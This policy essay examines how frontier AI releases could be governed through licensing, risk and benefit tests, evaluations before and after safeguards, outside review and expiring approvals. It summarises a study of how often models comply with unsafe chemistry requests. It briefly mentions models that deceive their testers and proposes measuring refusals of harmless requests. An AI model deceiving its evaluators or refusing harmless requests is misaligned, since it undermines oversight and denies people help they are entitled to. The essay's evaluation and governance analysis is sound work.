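Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who wanted AI models released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June instead ruled out mandatory licensing and gave the government up to 30 days to review certain models that developers submit voluntarily. In July an outgoing adviser confirmed that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval in October.

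Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary scheme misses the developers who most need supervision. It argues that mandatory review would be workable, at least for cybersecurity, because testers can establish fairly objectively whether a model finds and exploits a flaw. Such tests answer the complaint that nobody can measure the danger, but only in that field.

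Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the present informal control may be worse. The government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut the models down for weeks. No published standard defined what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Under a formal process, companies would at least get reasons and could appeal. This argument should persuade anyone who expects officials to intervene in releases regardless of the law.

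In the United States, critics also object on constitutional grounds, saying that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech looks like censorship in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that approval could be lawful even if the Constitution protects a model's output, because a formal procedure gives developers enough legal safeguards. This dispute applies to any approval rule, whether or not officials consider benefits.

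The FDA evaluates both a drug's safety and its benefits, but most people in this debate discuss only safety. Hassett wanted proof of safety, and a cyber benchmark measures danger. The critics come closest to asking for an evaluation of benefits too, since they insist that any safety evaluation should count the lives lost to delay, which a regulator who may consider only risk has no reason to do.

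### Comparing the rules

A regulator could set only a risk limit, add a benefit test for every system, or add the test only for high-stakes systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 low-stakes tools and 10 high-stakes systems all meet the risk limit. Ninety of the tools do 2 units of net good each, and the other ten do 1 unit of net harm each. Seven of the high-stakes systems do 20 units of net good each, and the other three do 30 units of net harm each. Testing a system for benefit reduces net good by 3 units, and the test is always accurate.

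| Rule | Net value of 100 low-stakes tools | Net value of 10 high-stakes systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit alone | 170 | 50 | 220 |
| Risk limit, then a benefit test for all | −120 | 110 | −10 |
| Risk limit, then a benefit test for high stakes only | 170 | 110 | 280 |

The burden of testing the small tools far exceeds the harm it prevents. Testing the high-stakes systems is worthwhile, provided the test is accurate. If officials rejected two of the seven good systems and approved one of the three bad ones, the high-stakes total would be 40, slightly less than with no test at all. A regulator without good evidence about benefits may therefore do better to keep to the limit until it has that evidence.

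The limited test seems the best of these rules, but it needs a definition of "high stakes". The reasons for having a benefit test suggest defining it as a use in which failures could cause serious and lasting harm, and in which the people harmed either did not choose the system or cannot judge it. Symptom advice would qualify, as would public access to a model's most dangerous cyber abilities. A general-purpose model as a whole would have to meet the risk limit, but its developer would have to show benefit only for the high-stakes uses or abilities. A regulator could judge a whole class of use once, as British ministers do for radiation, so that each developer doesn't have to repeat the work.

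The limit should come from outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They also note that developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and that little is known about how developers make those decisions. A rule that applied only at public release would miss any harm done before then.

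Some analysts prefer to combine risk and benefit into one figure. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), on complex models in engineering, defines model risk to include downstream benefits, which makes it easier to compare ways of doing a job. But a safe system that achieves little and a dangerous one that achieves a great deal can have the same combined figure. Although this may not matter to an engineer choosing between two inspection methods, a regulator deciding what the public should be exposed to needs separate figures for risk and benefit.

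### Results before and after mitigation

Whatever the rule, a reader of a company's evidence should be able to tell which claim each result supports. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to test a version of each model that refuses nothing as well as the version with its safeguards on. Testing the first shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Testing the second shows how often the safeguards hold. The two results lead to different decisions in combination:

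| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find no dangerous abilities | Release looks safe, even as a download | Release may be safe, but a stronger model will need better safeguards |
| Testers find dangerous abilities | Release only through the company's own servers, with the model well protected against theft | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

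When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the leading developers, OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had published results only from a "low-refusal" version of its models. Meta had published a single vague sentence about weapons risks.

They then tried the method on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models rarely refused. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro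 scored lower on the multiple-choice questions and also complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests.

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, but if the limit is 80%, all four models could be released. Even complete test results can't determine the right limit, so they can't establish whether the risk is acceptable. The test also used only 39 requests, so GPT-4o's true compliance rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

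The method creates a security risk because some companies would have to build a model that refuses nothing, and a thief could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. They also concede that the method addresses misuse but does little to address models that deceive their testers.

Bowen and colleagues describe a view that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing safety case, either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of safety cases, because a proper one continues until the system goes out of use. But both groups want evidence that is useful after release, and tests run without safeguards would provide it. With those results, Anthropic would have known at once what its contractors could access while the biological classifiers were off.

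Developers should add a third result, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses before and after mitigation. This figure is needed to estimate how much benefit the safeguard removes.

### Baselines and break-even points

A company should name its baseline before it sees the results, or it can pick whichever alternative its system beats. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that sets a baseline. A state would license companies to provide medical care through AI, and a company would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

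The comparison in the model law's test is clear, but it may be the wrong one. In the earlier example, nurses miss 100 emergencies per million enquiries, the filtered chatbot misses 150, and 200 go unnoticed if the chatbot is never released. The chatbot would fail the test but still help patients who cannot reach a nurse. A company could report both comparisons and say which one its decision depends on. The drawback is that it would have to gather data on the existing service.

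The company should also state the break-even effectiveness in advance, so that anyone can see whether "harm cut by half" is enough. The MASAI researchers similarly decided before their breast-screening trial how many more interval cancers they would tolerate. To calculate the figure, a developer has to publish rough estimates of benefit and harm, which will embarrass it if they prove wrong and may help people who sue it. It can reduce the risk of embarrassment by giving a range. If the break-even point lies somewhere between 30% and 60% and the filter removes 50% of the harm, nobody yet knows whether the release does net good.

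### Separate signatures and careful advertising

Anthropic's policy already separates the risk assessment from the risk-benefit determination, but the same two executives decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Someone convinced of the benefits may judge the evidence on risk more leniently.

A company could have one person sign off on the risk before seeing the case for benefit, and another sign off on the benefit afterwards. Either could stop the release. British reactors need approval from different bodies for much the same reason. Using two signatories takes longer, and a company with five employees would have to pay an outsider. Each signatory might also assume that the other had covered an issue that isn't clearly assigned to either, such as the effect on patients whose questions the filter refuses. The document therefore needs one named person who checks for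 gaps but cannot overrule either signatory.

The same separation should apply to advertising, as it does in American tobacco law. A developer that had tested only its model's answers could advertise that the model gave fewer bad answers in tests, but not that it made users healthier. A regulator would need to check that people understood the difference, since many smokers thought "light" cigarettes were safer. However, American courts protect truthful advertising, and a strict rule could keep useful facts from patients choosing between two chatbots. Requiring the company to state its baseline and the kind of test it used would restrict less speech than a ban.

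### What outside review can catch

METR's original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report is a good test of outside review. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

METR thought that the sample in Anthropic's staff survey was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and pointed out that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

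METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

A company's own staff find this distinction hard to make. A reviewer asked only whether the risk was low would have said yes, and the miscounted answer and weak survey would have stayed in the report as apparent support. Anthropic was also expected to revise the report in response.

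But METR reviewed a model that was already in use, and some of the evidence existed only because the model had been released. The review also depended on unpublished material that Anthropic chose to share. Few organisations have the skills for such work, and METR specialises in testing dangerous abilities. A review of benefits would need different people, such as health economists for the symptom chatbot, and would add to the cost.

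### Approval that expires

Some evidence can come only from use, so a regulator may have to approve a system before the case for it is complete. If the approval has an expiry date, the company has to collect the remaining evidence. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, reports that a commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator has recommended this for medical AI. A new device would get a provisional approval, named after the plates on learner drivers' cars, and its manufacturer would have to prove it safe in real use before getting full approval.

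The Cicero Institute's model law also has a two-year provisional licence. If the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company gets the licence automatically on its own sworn statement. This protects applicants from the delays that tobacco companies have faced at the FDA, but it also means that an overworked office would approve systems nobody had examined. A safer default would let the company start with a small number of patients while it waited.

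Frequent updates are a harder problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and argues for regulating companies instead of individual models. If every update cancelled an approval, no regulator could keep up. Drug law offers a compromise. As *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes, a company that significantly changes a medicine's formulation needs a new review before it can sell the changed product. An AI developer could agree in advance which changes count as significant, such as any update that alters the chatbot's advice in more than 1% of a fixed set of emergencies.

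Letting an approval expire can hurt people who rely on the system, as the threat of losing clozapine did. The approval should therefore specify what happens if the data are late. The health service might stop enrolling new patients but keep the chatbot running for existing ones until a nurse line could take over.

### When safety documents become a ritual

All of this produces paperwork, which can make people feel safe when they are not. The classic warning is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod aircraft fire over Afghanistan. The aircraft's safety case took four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000. According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

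*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft went wrong. The Ministry of Defence had the aircraft's manufacturers write it. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base took no part, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although about 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with. One of those risks, fuel leaking near very hot pipes in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression, killed the crew.

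Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many military safety cases. The cases were too long and gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. Their writers argued that a system was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked that people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that writing a document after the fact, to satisfy a requirement, encourages people to confirm what they already believe.

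He still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter, easier to read and written with the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would assume the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Wilkinson reviewed a paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson that criticises safety cases. He thinks that the Nimrod gets too much attention, and that the published record of North Sea oil does not support the claim that safety cases fail there. The Nimrod example shows that a large and expensive document can fail to identify an obvious danger, but a single example cannot show how often the method fails.

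A positive case is more prone to this problem than a safety case because it has two claims to document. The first page should list every unresolved risk, and nobody should sign the document until the serious ones are resolved. For the symptom chatbot, the nurses who follow up its conversations should help write the document, since they will see its mistakes first. An outside reviewer should recalculate at least one important figure from the original data. METR could have found a miscounted answer this way, even in an otherwise tidy report.

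Audits need to cover substance as well as procedure. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review expressly excludes whether the outcomes were good. Such a review can catch broken promises, but it would have passed the Nimrod safety case if everyone had filled in the right forms. A regulator could also ask each company how many releases it had delayed or changed because of its documents. If there are none after several years, the regulator should find out whether the company has been very careful or the documents are a formality.

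### A release memo, rewritten

Suppose the maker of the symptom chatbot tests its new filter on records of 2,000 past emergencies. The chatbot missed 600 of them without the filter and 300 with it. The project manager writes a one-line release memo: "Harm cut by half, therefore ready."

The first half of that sentence is well supported, at least for past cases. The second half does not follow from it. With about 1,000 emergencies in every million enquiries, a version that kept the claims apart might read:

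> The head of testing signs the finding on harm reduction. On past cases, the filter cuts missed emergencies from 300 to 150 per million enquiries, but it also sends more people to hospital unnecessarily. We have not tested whether patients follow the advice. The health service's safety officer signs the finding on acceptable risk. The chatbot does not meet the limit of 120 missed emergencies per million that the health service set before the test. Our estimate is 150, with a plausible range of 134 to 166. An independent health economist signs the finding on net benefit, which is possible but unproven. Without the chatbot, an estimated 200 emergencies per million would be missed. To break even, the filter must prevent 43% of the chatbot's misses. It prevents 50%, but the baseline comes from a small survey. The decision is not to release the chatbot, and to test it again with a nurse reviewing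 doubtful conversations.

The filter has to cut missed emergencies by 43%, from 300 per million to 170, for the chatbot to do no net harm. Compared with having no chatbot, the filtered version sends 3,000 more people per million to hospital unnecessarily. A panel of patients and doctors has decided that 100 such trips are as bad as one missed emergency, so the extra trips are as bad as 30 missed emergencies. According to the survey, 200 emergencies per million go unnoticed at present, which puts the limit for the chatbot at 170. With the filter it misses 150, a net gain equal to catching 20 more emergencies. If the survey was slightly wrong and only 180 go unnoticed at present, the whole gain disappears.

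With the rewritten memo, the decision changes and the maker knows what to do next. Suppose that with a nurse's review the chatbot misses 220 of the 2,000 past emergencies, or 110 per million. The plausible range is 96 to 124, so the true figure could still be above the limit. If the miss rate stayed the same, testing another 4,000 emergencies would narrow the range to about 102 to 118, and the safety officer could then sign.

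The economist would still need better evidence about patients. The health service could approve the chatbot for one year and introduce it in randomly chosen clinics first, sending each update to one district before the rest. If the chatbot reduced missed emergencies from 200 to 110 per million enquiries, a comparison with about 300,000 enquiries in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. After subtracting 30 for the unnecessary trips, the 90 fewer missed emergencies would be equivalent to preventing 60. The nurse's review costs $500,000 per million enquiries, or about $8,300 for each of those 60, and the health service could compare that with what the same money would achieve if spent on its phone line.

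Until the results arrive, the maker could advertise that its filter halved missed emergencies in tests on past cases, but not that patients would be better off using the chatbot.
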